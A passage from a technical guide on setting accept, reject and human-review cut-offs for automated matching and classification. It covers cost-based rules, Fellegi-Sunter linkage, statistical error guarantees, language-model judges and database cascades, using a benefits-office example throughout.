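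Gupta also tried four language models with two prompts each and recalibrated their scores. At a cut-off of 0.80, seven of the eight combinations sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth automatically routed 19 of 1,000 tickets. No combination was right more than 48% of the time. The models were fairly small and the prompts didn't define the categories, so this is weak evidence about today's best models. But sending nearly every ticket to a person was right for those scores, since automating would have cost more than sorting by hand.

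As Moon's tests suggested, writing the penalties for error into the prompt is a poor substitute for a cut-off in the rule. By the formula in *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a model that should answer only when it is at least 98% sure must lose 49 points for each wrong answer if it earns one point for each right answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that even the leading models at the time mostly ignored penalties stated in the prompt.

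### Earlier versions of the rule

The general idea is usually credited to Chow's (1970) paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. "Reject" in the title means declining to answer, which for the office means sending the pair to a clerk. If every error costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. For a yes-or-no question, it should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and decline in between. The band is symmetrical because both errors cost the same. If the office's false matches cost only 10, its cut-offs would be 0.90 and 0.10.

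*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to know whether a probability is above the cut-off. If *c* is 0.2, for example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Errors in probabilities near the cut-offs still matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class does better.

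Record linkage had a cost-based rule two years before Chow's paper. Tepping (1968), in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, wanted to match subscription orders to the subscriber lists of two large magazine publishers. Staff at one publisher estimated what each of five actions would cost:

| Action | Cost if the records match | Cost if they don't | Cheapest at a match probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
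| Link | $0.00 | $6.01 | above 0.92 |
| Link for now, and seek more information | $0.41 | $1.13 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Do nothing until there is more information | $0.77 | $0.77 | never |
| Treat as different for now, and seek more information | $0.82 | $0.41 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| Treat as different | $2.59 | $0.00 | below 0.19 |

At these costs, acting provisionally while someone checked was always better than waiting. The benefits office can do something similar for unclear pairs by sending a notice and continuing to pay.

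Tepping sorted about 192,000 pairs into 52 classes by how well they agreed, and had at least two people judge which pairs were matches. One class contained 56 pairs, 26 of them matches. The publisher's existing rule linked all 56, and the 30 wrong links cost $180. Treating all 56 as provisionally different would have cost $34. Over the whole sample, the new rule reduced the expected cost from $1,800 to about $950. These figures probably overstate the saving, because Tepping chose the actions and measured their cost on the same pairs, and some classes contained fewer than 20 pairs.

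### Fellegi and Sunter's theorem

Fellegi and Sunter set the cut-offs from error rates instead of costs. For each possible pattern of agreement, let *m* be its probability among matches and *u* its probability among non-matches. The user chooses μ, the share of non-matches that the rule may link, and λ, the share of matches that it may declare non-links. The rule ranks the patterns from highest to lowest *m*/*u*. It links patterns from the top until their *u*-probabilities add up to μ, and declares non-links from the bottom until their *m*-probabilities add up to λ. The patterns left in the middle are possible links. They proved that, among all rules that use the same comparisons and have these error rates, this one leaves the smallest share of pairs undecided.

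For example, suppose the office compares only first names and surnames, with the *m*- and *u*-probabilities used earlier, and that the two fields are independent:

| What agrees | Matches | Non-matches | *m*/*u* | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both names | 1,620 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.994 |
| Surname only | 180 | 480 | 18 | 0.27 |
| First name only | 180 | 1,950 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20 | 95,560 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

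If μ is 0.01% and λ is 1%, the rule links the top row, rejects the bottom row and sends the other 2,790 pairs to clerks. No other rule based on these two comparisons can send fewer without making more errors.

With μ at 0.1%, linking the whole surname row would exceed the limit. To reach the limit exactly, the theorem's rule links about 18% of that row at random. An office would find it hard to explain a random choice to a claimant, so in practice it would choose limits that put the cut-off between two rows.

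With the cost-based cut-offs, the office would instead accept the top row and send only the 660 surname pairs to clerks. It would reject the 2,130 first-name pairs, which fall below 0.10, because reviewing them would cost 2,130 and find 180 matches worth 1,800. The office would knowingly miss 10% of the matches to save clerks' time.

The two approaches also give different results when matches become rarer. If the office compares 500,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are still matches, about 50 non-matches agree on both names, and the match probability of the top row falls to 0.97. The cost-based rule sends that row to clerks, while the theorem's rule still links it because the base rate has no effect on μ or λ. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledged that the base rate would matter if one minimised a general loss function, and suggested that losses could guide the choice of error rates.

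The two approaches are still closely related, because any two cut-offs on *m*/*u*, including those derived from costs, are optimal in the theorem's sense for some pair of error rates. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* describes Tepping's rule as "functionally equivalent".

The theorem assumes that the user knows *m* and *u*, and that the pairs are either drawn at random from the two files or include every possible comparison. It doesn't assume that the fields are independent, although the usual ways of estimating *m* and *u* do. Winkler warns that the rule's optimality depends heavily on the accuracy of those estimates.

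Elections Canada found the resulting thresholds hard to use. Block complained that they had "no meaning outside the linkage process", and proposed comparing the match probability directly with a tolerance for each type of error. Elections Canada couldn't defer decisions, so it would have had to drop one tolerance and leave that type of error uncontrolled. A single cut-off based on the costs of both types of error avoids this problem.

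### When a record can match only one other

The theorem treats each pair separately, but the pairs aren't independent. Suppose one payment record resembles two records in the other agency's file, and each pair on its own has a match probability of 0.98. If that file lists each person once, at most one of the pairs is a match, so a rule that accepts both makes at least one error. The odds are then about 49 to 49 to 1 for the first record, the second record and neither. Each pair now has a match probability of about 0.49, so a clerk should review both.

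A common fix, proposed by Jaro in 1989, is to choose the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight and then apply the cut-offs. This doesn't help when candidates tie. Sadinle's *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) gives the example of a record for a John Doe born in 1990, with no day or month. The other file contains John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe, all born in 1990. If their weights are equal and positive, Jaro's method picks one arbitrarily.

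Sadinle instead estimates the probability of each complete set of links, which gives the probability that a record matches each candidate or none of them. The loss function then puts a price on four outcomes for each record. With the office's costs, they could be:

| Outcome for one record | Cost |
|---|---|
| Left undecided, for a clerk | 1 |
| Left unlinked, although it has a match | 10 |
| Linked, although it has no match | 50 |
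| Linked to the wrong record, although the right one is in the file | 60 |

The last cost is 60 because the mistake is both a false match and a missed match. Under these costs, Sadinle's rule links a record to a candidate only if

probability of that candidate > 0.98 + 0.2 × probability that the record matches a different candidate

Sadinle's rule leaves the record unlinked if the probability of no match is above 0.90, and otherwise leaves it undecided. With one candidate, the cut-offs are 0.98 and 0.10, as before. If the office has to decide every case, the rule also gives a cut-off of 0.83.

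The results differ when a record has several weak candidates. If there are three, each with a probability of 0.09, a rule that looks at one pair at a time rejects them all, because each is below 0.10. But the record has a 27% chance of a match, so leaving it unlinked costs 2.7 on average. A review costs only 1, so Sadinle's rule sends the record to a clerk.

In Sadinle's simulations, each file had 500 records with only a name, age and occupation to compare. The Fellegi-Sunter approach did very well when the files had most people in common. When only 10% of people were in both files, it produced many false matches, and letting it leave cases undecided hardly helped. Sadinle's method was far more accurate and left fewer records undecided.

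This improvement seems to have come from a better starting assumption about how many records match. The one-to-one constraint doesn't explain it, because the Fellegi-Sunter version in the test already used Jaro's fix. Sadinle also tried a Bayesian version that treated every set of one-to-one links as equally likely beforehand, and it performed about the same as Fellegi-Sunter. The better assumption is still a good reason to use the method, since matches are rare in most offices' files.

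The constraint is also wrong for some tasks, such as finding people who claimed twice, because it assumes that neither file contains duplicates. For other tasks, an office that scores pairs separately can get much of the benefit by sending every record with more than one plausible candidate to a clerk.

### Estimating the costs

The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate, because it is mostly staff time. A missed match costs whatever the office overpays until the next check, less what it recovers. A one-child family that wrongly receives UK Child Benefit for a year gets about £1,400.

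The harm from a false match is harder to estimate because most of it falls on someone outside the office. The office might record only a phone call and an appeal, perhaps 3 reviews' worth of work. With *F* at 3, the upper cut-off is 0.67, and the office would stop Ms Kowalska's payment automatically. Including her weeks without money, the cost of borrowing and the chance that she never appeals might bring *F* to 50, so leaving out those harms would do far more damage than estimating them badly.

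Some organisations at least rank the errors. According to Block, Elections Canada considers a false match more serious than a missed one, partly because it is harder to correct.

If nobody will estimate the costs of error, the office can work them out from a proposed pair of cut-offs. An upper cut-off of *t* implies that a false match costs as much as 1/(1 − *t*) reviews, so the placeholder of 0.95 implies that a wrongly stopped payment costs as much as 20 reviews. The lower placeholder of 0.20 implies that a missed match costs as much as 5 reviews. The programmer's original cut-off of 0.5, with no review, implies that stopping an innocent person's payment is no worse than overpaying someone, which few managers would agree to in writing. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for the "equivalent" costs implied by a pair of cut-offs.

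The office should also check how much the cut-offs move when its estimates change:

| False match | Missed match | Review | Single cut-off | Upper cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

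Doubling or halving the cost of a false match moves the match weight needed for acceptance by only about one point. If the office is sure that the cost is between 25 and 100, it can accept every pair with a match probability above 0.99 and review every pair between 0.10 and 0.96. The decision depends on the exact cost only for pairs between 0.96 and 0.99.

Mistakes within that range add little to the average cost. If the office accepts a pair at 0.97 that it should have reviewed, it loses 0.5 on average. Gupta found a similar pattern. The best cut-off, 0.60, had a cost of 0.47 per ticket, compared with 0.51 at a cut-off of 0.50 and 0.49 at 0.70. Tepping admitted that the costs of errors depend largely on judgement but still found rough guesses "extremely useful".

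The accuracy of the score may be a bigger problem than the costs. To use a cut-off of 0.98 rather than 0.96, the office has to be able to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. By Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring a 2% error rate to within a quarter of its value takes 3,200 labelled pairs.

The costs also differ between actions. If a mistaken letter costs 2, the office can send letters automatically above 0.50, and Ms Kowalska would get one. If wrongly terminating a claim and reclaiming past payments costs 500, the cut-off for doing so automatically is 0.998. The costs can also differ between people, since a missed payment hurts a family with no savings more. Tepping advised treating each such type of record as a separate problem.

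### Harms that the office shouldn't trade

Some people would object to the whole calculation because a week without money for food and an hour of a clerk's time have no common unit, and the person who goes without the money doesn't share in the savings. On this view, the office should cap the harm and minimise its costs only within that cap. The argument also has a technical version. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the cost of abstaining can be hard to set when errors have different physical units, and that one can limit the error among accepted cases instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the costs are usually unknown in practice.

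The usual reply is that a cap implies a cost. Franc and colleagues proved that minimising cost, limiting the error and guaranteeing a share of automatic decisions all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and abstains above a threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) found that the best rule under a limit on undecided cases is also the one that some fixed cost of abstaining would produce. If a cap pushes the office's upper cut-off to 0.995, the office is implicitly treating a false match as 200 times as costly as a review.

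The reply is correct for one model and one set of cases, but the two approaches give different cut-offs when circumstances change. As long as clerks are available, the upper cut-off depends only on *F* and *R*, so larger savings from catching ineligible claimants never justify more wrongly stopped payments. A shortage of clerks does justify more, because it raises the cost of a review. If that cost rises from 1 to 5, the upper cut-off falls from 0.98 to 0.90, and up to one in ten of the newly accepted matches is wrong. Under a cap, the cut-off stays the same and the queue gets longer.

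HMRC faced this choice when it ran short of experienced staff for the payroll check, and it suspended payments before checking. With a cap on wrongful suspensions, it would have had to open fewer enquiries or wait for staff.

A cap therefore seems better for suspensions and terminations, but the office should still calculate the price the cap implies and check that it is willing to pay it. Costs are good enough for setting the lower cut-off and the cut-offs for letters and requests for data, where most of the losses fall on the office itself.

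## Setting the cut-offs from an error limit or a review budget

A cap on wrongful suspensions only helps if the benefits office can tell whether its rule stays under the cap. Suppose the office decides that at most 2% of its automatic accepts may be wrong. It would have to investigate every accepted match to know the exact share, so in practice it investigates a sample and settles for a statement like "at most 2% are wrong, with 95% confidence".

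### How many labelled cases an error limit needs

The simplest case is a random sample of accepted matches in which a clerk finds no errors. If 2% of all accepted matches were wrong, each sampled match would have a 98% chance of being right, and all *n* of them would be right with probability 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 149. So the office can make its statement if the clerk checks 149 sampled matches and finds no errors. For a 1% limit, the clerk would have to check 299.

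The 95% describes how reliable the check is, not how likely an approved rule is to meet the limit. A rule that breaks the limit passes at most 5% of the time, so an office that tests dozens of such rules may still approve a few.

When the clerk does find errors, the office can use the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the error rate at which a sample would have this few errors only 5% of the time. A spreadsheet can calculate it as `BETA.INV(0.95, errors + 1, n - errors)`.

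| Errors found | Accepted matches needed for a 2% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 386 | 773 |

The smallest sample often fails a rule that meets the limit. If only 1% of the office's accepted matches are wrong, which is half the limit, a sample of 149 has a 78% chance of containing at least one error and failing the check. Labelling 386 matches and allowing three errors raises the rule's chance of passing from 22% to 46%. To pass reliably, an office needs either a rule with an error rate well below the limit or a lot of labels.

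The office's first rule isn't close to meeting the error limit. In the labelled sample described earlier, 16 of 300 accepted matches (5.3%) were wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the office can claim only that at most about 8% of accepted matches are wrong.

The same arithmetic works for missed matches, but known matches are harder to find. To show that the rule rejects at most 10% of true matches, the office needs at least 29 known matches, none of them rejected. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to label about 1,450 random pairs to find 29.

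All of this assumes that the clerk's labels are right and that later cases resemble the sampled ones, including in how rare matches are.

### Why searching for the best cut-off breaks the guarantee

The bound holds for one cut-off that the office chose before it saw the labels. But most offices would naturally try many cut-offs on the same labelled pairs and keep the lowest one that passes.

Suppose that above 0.90 the score doesn't help tell right matches from wrong ones, so just over 2% of accepted matches are wrong wherever the office puts the cut-off in that range. The office labels 386 pairs from the range, sorts them by score, and looks for any cut-off at which the pairs above it pass the 2% check. Every cut-off breaks the limit, but the office has about an 11% chance of finding one that passes, instead of the intended 5%. The chance is also about 11% if the office uses one cut-off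 but labels pairs one at a time and stops as soon as the bound meets the limit.

The chance of wrongly passing a prompt is higher when the attempts have less in common. If the office tries 20 prompts, each on its own 149 labelled pairs, and all 20 have error rates just over the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of cut-offs tried, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 20 cut-offs, each has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the number of error-free matches needed from 149 to 297. That number grows slowly, reaching 491 with 1,000 cut-offs. The correction is usually stricter than it has to be, because neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same pairs.

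Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order avoids that drawback. The office lists them from strictest to loosest before it sees any labels, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can only approve a bad cut-off if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. But one early failure ends the search. A very strict cut-off with only 100 labelled matches above it fails even if all 100 are right, so the list has to start at a cut-off with enough matches above it.

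The office can also use any method to choose a cut-off on one set of labelled pairs, then test only that cut-off on fresh pairs. This is the easiest approach to explain to an auditor, but it uses more labels, and if the cut-off fails, the office can't adjust it and test it again on the same fresh pairs.

If the office wants to look at the results as they come in, it needs a test designed for that. One kind works like a series of bets. The office starts with one unit of money and, before each label arrives, bets that the match is right, at odds that would be fair if exactly 2% were wrong. If the rule breaks the limit, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the office looks. With a moderate bet, each right match adds 1% to the money and each wrong one takes away 49%. To reach 20 units, the office then needs 302 right matches if there are no errors, and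 about 68 more for each error. Being able to stop at any time takes roughly twice as many labels as a test with a fixed sample size.

### An error limit for language-model judges

A language-model judge decides whether another model's answer is correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the exact binomial bound to such judges. The judge first decides from memory, and the system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the judge reads three web search results and decides again, and a second threshold applies. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the case would go to a person. The two thresholds apply to separate verdicts, so they aren't an upper and a lower cut-off on one score.

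The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, had two models answer them, and tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They split the cases in half 100 times, chose the thresholds on one half and measured the errors on the other. The average error rate was at or below the limit in every combination. This is good evidence but not quite a test of the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns how often a single choice of thresholds goes over the limit, and an average doesn't show that.

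The guarantee itself holds for a fixed pair of thresholds. The system doesn't fix them, since it searches up to a million pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested a stricter variant with a Bonferroni correction for the whole search. These are the shares of cases that the system decided when an 8-billion-parameter model was both answerer and judge:

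| Dataset | 10% limit, basic | 10% limit, corrected | 20% limit, basic | 20% limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

The true penalty for a valid search probably lies between the two columns, because many of the pairs are near-duplicates. A shorter list of thresholds, fixed in advance, would have been better.

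The limits in the table are also loose. At a 5% limit, still higher than the benefits office would allow, even the basic version decided at most 21% of cases in any combination. These were small judges working on trivia, and a stronger model with better evidence should do much better. But an error limit only makes the system abstain until the verdicts it accepts are accurate enough, and doesn't make the judge itself more accurate.

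On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several sources, the system decided 5% of cases at a 20% error limit when the judge used only its memory, and 74% when it had web search results. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence raised the share only to 7%. The researchers credit the evidence for the gain, but the search prompt reached 57% even with no search results in it, so much of the gain on this dataset seems to come from the prompt's wording.

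### Filters inside databases

Database systems now let people write a condition in plain language and have a language model apply it to every row. For example, a complaints team could ask for all letters where the answer to "Is this a complaint?" is yes. Google's BigQuery and Snowflake's Cortex AISQL offer this commercially, and LOTUS is a well-known research system. The model's mistakes are easy to overlook because the next step in the query receives an ordinary list of rows.

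Running a strong model on a million rows is expensive, so many systems use a model cascade. A cheap model scores every row, and the system sends only the rows that score between two thresholds, the review band, to the strong model, known as the oracle. The user sets a target, such as 95% precision and 95% recall. The system then labels a sample with the oracle to find thresholds that should meet the target, usually with a guarantee of missing it at most 5% of the time.

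Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, tested whether these guarantees hold. They assembled 42 benchmarks of 1,000 to 973,085 records and ran each method 1,000 times on each benchmark. They counted a guarantee as broken only if the method missed its target significantly more often than the allowed 5%.

At a 95% target, LOTUS's guarantee failed on 90.5% of the benchmarks. ScaleDoc, a research system designed to guarantee a minimum F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), failed on 64.3%. The lower of LOTUS's precision and recall had a median of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.19. ScaleDoc's median F1 was 0.945, just short of the target, but its worst was 0.09. With the target lowered to 70%, LOTUS still failed on 71.4% of benchmarks. The audit also ran a recent two-threshold version of a method called BARGAIN, which never failed significantly.

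Marchant and colleagues were promoting their own method, ACTIS, and they rewrote LOTUS's threshold routine to make it faster. They didn't test BigQuery or Snowflake. But they released their code, and gaps this large are hard to attribute to a biased set-up.

#### What went wrong

The explanations come from reading the papers and briefly inspecting the code, and the researchers didn't test how much each flaw contributed. Several of the flaws are versions of the mistakes above.

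LOTUS estimates its margin of error from the spread of the sampled labels. If the ten highest-scoring rows in the sample are all correct, the spread and therefore the margin are zero, and the system treats the top of the range as error-free. The exact binomial bound for ten correct answers out of ten allows an error rate of up to 26%. LOTUS also samples high-scoring rows more heavily, which is sensible, but the released code doesn't reweight them to correct for this when it estimates precision.

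ScaleDoc searches over many thresholds without correcting for the search. Its paper derives a safety margin, but the released program doesn't subtract it. The program also doesn't take the permitted failure rate as an input, so a user who wants at most 1% failures gets the same thresholds as one who would accept 10%.

#### The proposed fix

ACTIS combines most of the remedies. It sets the lower threshold first, using recall alone, by testing candidates in a fixed order until one fails. It then sets the upper threshold the same way, using precision. With 50 lower and 500 upper candidates, a full correction would divide the 5% by 25,000. ACTIS gives half of the 5% to each threshold and divides only the precision half by 50, so testing more upper thresholds doesn't make the correction stricter. It also labels more of the informative rows and reweights them to correct for the oversampling, uses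 a test that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly, and stops when another batch of labels would cost more than it saves.

The default version uses an approximation that is reliable only in large samples, so the researchers added three safeguards against lucky early streaks. Without them, the method exceeded its permitted failure rate in up to 3.6% of the scenarios, in one case failing 23% of the time when the limit was 5%. With them, it never exceeded the limit significantly.

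A guarantee that holds is more expensive than one that doesn't. These are the shares of rows that each method sent to the oracle at the 95% target, with a small GPT-5.6 model as the cheap model:

| Benchmark | Lowest possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS (guarantee broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 44.5% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 22.3% |
| Wiki | 37.0% | 71.1% | 83.1% | 26.1% |
| Review | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% | 7.4% |
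| PubMed, one query | 0.0% | 15.3% | 24.8% | 9.4% |

On three of the four, LOTUS sent fewer rows to the oracle than any method would need to meet the target, so it saved calls only by making too many errors. ACTIS did about as well as BARGAIN or better on 39 of the 42 benchmarks, but when the cheap model was weak, it could still send nearly every row to the oracle. On Court, it sent 97%.

#### Accuracy compared with what?

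In all of these systems, an answer counts as right if it matches the one the oracle would have given. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction for overall accuracy. True accuracy is at least the rate of agreement with the oracle minus the oracle's error rate. If a cascade agrees with the oracle on 95% of cases and the oracle is wrong on 8%, true accuracy is at least 87%.

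Even that formula is too optimistic when matches are rare. A cascade that copied the benefits office's first rule perfectly would be 99.7% accurate, but 5.2% of its accepted matches would be wrong. The office should therefore label its sample using better evidence and use agreement with a stronger model only to assess cost-cutting.

ACTIS's precision target covers every row the filter returns, including those the oracle decided, which count as right by definition. This is a second problem for anyone who wants to limit wrong automatic accepts. If half of the returned rows came from the oracle, 10% of the automatic accepts could be wrong and the filter would still meet a 95% target.

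#### Other cascade studies

LOTUS looks much better in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared four systems on ten tasks. LOTUS met a 95% target in 98.2% of runs. BARGAIN was the most reliable but sent more cases to the oracle. ScaleDoc met the target in at least 95% of runs on only four of the ten tasks.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Hou and colleagues set a target for overall accuracy and had to adapt LOTUS to it. The systems and models also differed, so the target may not explain the whole gap. When matches are as rare as they are at the benefits office, a filter can meet such a target by rejecting every pair, so a guarantee on overall accuracy gives the office almost no information about wrongful suspensions.

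The study's more useful idea is a way to find out why a cascade sends so many cases upward. Hou and colleagues labelled every record with the oracle and calculated how many calls the best possible cut-offs would have saved. In seven combinations of system and task, the scores were too poor for any cut-offs to save even half of the calls. In five others, the best cut-offs would have saved at least 80%, but the system saved less than half. The benefits office can do a rough version of this on its labelled pairs. It needs a better score if even the best cut-offs leave a wide review band, and better cut-offs otherwise.

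CascadeFilter adds a middle step. A small model reads short extracts, then the full document if it is unsure, and passes the case to the oracle if it is still unsure. Changing the first threshold changes which cases reach the second, so He and colleagues search up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds. They test in a fixed order along the second threshold and divide the 5% only among the 32 values of the first. They report an average accuracy of 93.8% at a 90% target, measured against reference labels rather than the oracle's answers.

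Those results are provisional. He and colleagues write that the settings of the competing methods and their own cost figures still need checking. They kept only the Yelp reviews on which three other models agreed, which probably removed many of the hard ones. The certificate covers only overall accuracy. On one task with few positive cases, accuracy was 0.907, but F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.594.

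### Setting the cut-offs from a review budget

An office may have a fixed number of clerks instead of an error limit. If they can check 300 pairs a week, the office has to decide which 300 to give them.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* treats this as choosing the two thresholds that give the best result within the budget. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the benefit of reviewing a pair with match probability *p* is the chance that the automatic decision would have been wrong, which is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is largest at 0.5, so the clerks should start with the pairs nearest 0.5 and work outwards.

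This result applies to the total number of correct decisions. The framework's main formula counts only the true matches found, which a rule could maximise by accepting every pair.

Equal costs do make sense for some purposes. Doidge and colleagues mention estimating how common a condition is in a population, where the aim may be to make as few errors as possible in total. They don't suit the benefits office, which decided that a false match costs 50 reviews and a missed match 10. Without a clerk, it would pay the expected cost of accepting or of rejecting, whichever is lower. A review saves that amount:

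| Match probability | Saved by a review if errors cost 1 each | Saved at the office's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.71 (the Kowalska pair) | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

Review is most valuable for a pair at 0.83, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. A clerk's time is therefore better spent on the Kowalska pair than on a pair at 0.50, although the Kowalska match is less uncertain.

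To use up a budget, the office sorts the pairs by how much a review would save and reviews those with the largest savings first. If the clerks run out of time when the next pair would save 5, they have covered the range from 0.50 to 0.90. The rule rejects every pair below that range and accepts every pair above it. The office can also use the saving on the next pair to decide whether to hire more clerks. Here, one more review would cost 1 and save 5, so the office should hire.

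An error limit changes the order in which clerks should review pairs. Suppose the office has fixed its upper cut-off at 0.98 and won't lower it when clerks are scarce. Payment then continues for every pair below 0.98 that nobody reviews, so reviewing one saves 10*p*, which rises with *p*. The clerks should start with the pairs just below 0.98, many of which involve ineligible claimants, and work down.

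The framework's simulations suggest that the first reviews raise F1 the most. With 10,000 simulated cases and scores concentrated near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% raised the best F1 to about 0.93, and further reviews helped less and less. On the developers' own record-matching system, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. Both figures were calculated without labelled data, assuming that the scores are calibrated and the clerks never make mistakes, so the second mainly shows that the system gives very confident scores. Reviewing even a small percentage of pairs can also be a lot of work. For the benefits office, 3% would be 3,000 reviews to find at most 2,000 matches.

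### Why F1 is a poor target

Many teams would skip the costs and choose the cut-off with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true matches accepted / (pairs accepted + all true matches)

The office's first rule has an F1 of 3,600 / (1,898 + 2,000), or 0.92.

Accepting one more pair with match probability *p* adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator of the formula and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, so the best cut-off is half the maximum F1. The framework takes this result from earlier work by Lipton and colleagues.

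The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. If the office's best F1 is 0.92, the cut-off is 0.46 and the rule stops Ms Kowalska's payment. With a worse model whose best F1 is 0.60, the cut-off falls to 0.30, and the rule acts even on pairs with a 70% chance of being wrong.

Choosing a cut-off by F1 also decides how bad a false match is relative to a missed one, without anyone discussing it. A single cut-off of 0.46 implies that a false match is 0.85 times as bad. The office had judged it 5 times as bad, but a cut-off chosen by F1 can never imply a ratio above 1.

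F1 has a separate problem when an office compares two matching systems. Doidge and colleagues, citing work by Hand and Christen, advise against using it to judge linkage quality because it depends on how many pairs each system links. F1 is a weighted average of precision and recall, and the weight on precision grows with the number of linked pairs, so two systems that link different numbers of pairs are scored with different weights.

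This could easily mislead the office. Suppose a supplier offers a system that accepts 1,900 true matches and 215 false ones, while the current rule accepts 1,800 and 98. Both have an F1 of 0.92. By the office's weighting, the current rule's errors are equivalent to 6,900 reviews and the new system's to 11,750. The new system would also cause 117 more people to lose their payments by mistake.

A guarantee on F1 therefore limits precision and recall only loosely. A system with an F1 of 0.95 can have a precision as low as 0.905, so nearly one accepted match in ten may be wrong. To guarantee that precision and recall are both at least 0.95, the office would have to require an F1 of at least 0.974. It is simpler to limit the share of false matches and then compare systems by how many true matches they find within that limit.

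## Handling the cases in the review band

Some pairs will score between the benefits office's cut-offs, wherever it sets them. For each one, the office can look for more evidence, ask a second model, ask a clerk, or leave the pair undecided and let a safe default apply. It should probably try these in that order. Ordinary code can often fetch new evidence at almost no cost, and that evidence may settle the pair. A second opinion on the same two records is limited by what those records contain.

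### Looking for more evidence

The Kowalska pair has a match probability of 0.71, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. The upper cut-off of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, so to pass it the office needs evidence at least 20 times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two. Suppose a previous address agrees in 80% of true matches and 1% of non-matches. If it agrees here, the match probability rises to 0.995. If it differs, the probability falls to 0.33 and the pair stays in the band, but the check has taken only a database query. HMRC's payroll check was a cruder version of this step.

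Human reviewers can't make up for missing fields. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* describes 5,972 pairs of patient records that agreed only on name, gender and date of birth. The matching algorithm rejected all of them, and human reviewers accepted 2,784. Those three fields aren't enough to tell who was right. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by reviewing difficult pairs themselves without knowing which were true matches. The fields they could see mattered more than how varied the pairs were. They also seemed to decide by comparing each pair with a mental picture of what a match looks like.

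It is also unclear whether a model should read the new evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave language models a registry to use when reviewing whether documents were current. The models detected faults no better than a plain lookup in the same registry, even after half of the registry's links were deleted and the models could still read both versions of the text. The test covered only 14 clauses, but it suggests that if the payroll file has a usable identifier, the office should let a program look it up.

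### Asking a second model

Statistics Canada has the clearest worked-out method for using a second model. *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025), published in full in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS* in 2026, starts with a match probability from Fellegi and Sunter's method. Pairs above 0.85 count as matches and pairs below 0.35 as non-matches. For the pairs in between, a Llama 3 model answers yes or no, running on the agency's own computers so that no records leave the building. The program then uses the answer as further imperfect evidence and updates the match probability with Bayes' rule.

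The update needs two rates for the model: its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity. For a pair with match probability *p*:

probability after "yes" = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

probability after "no" = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

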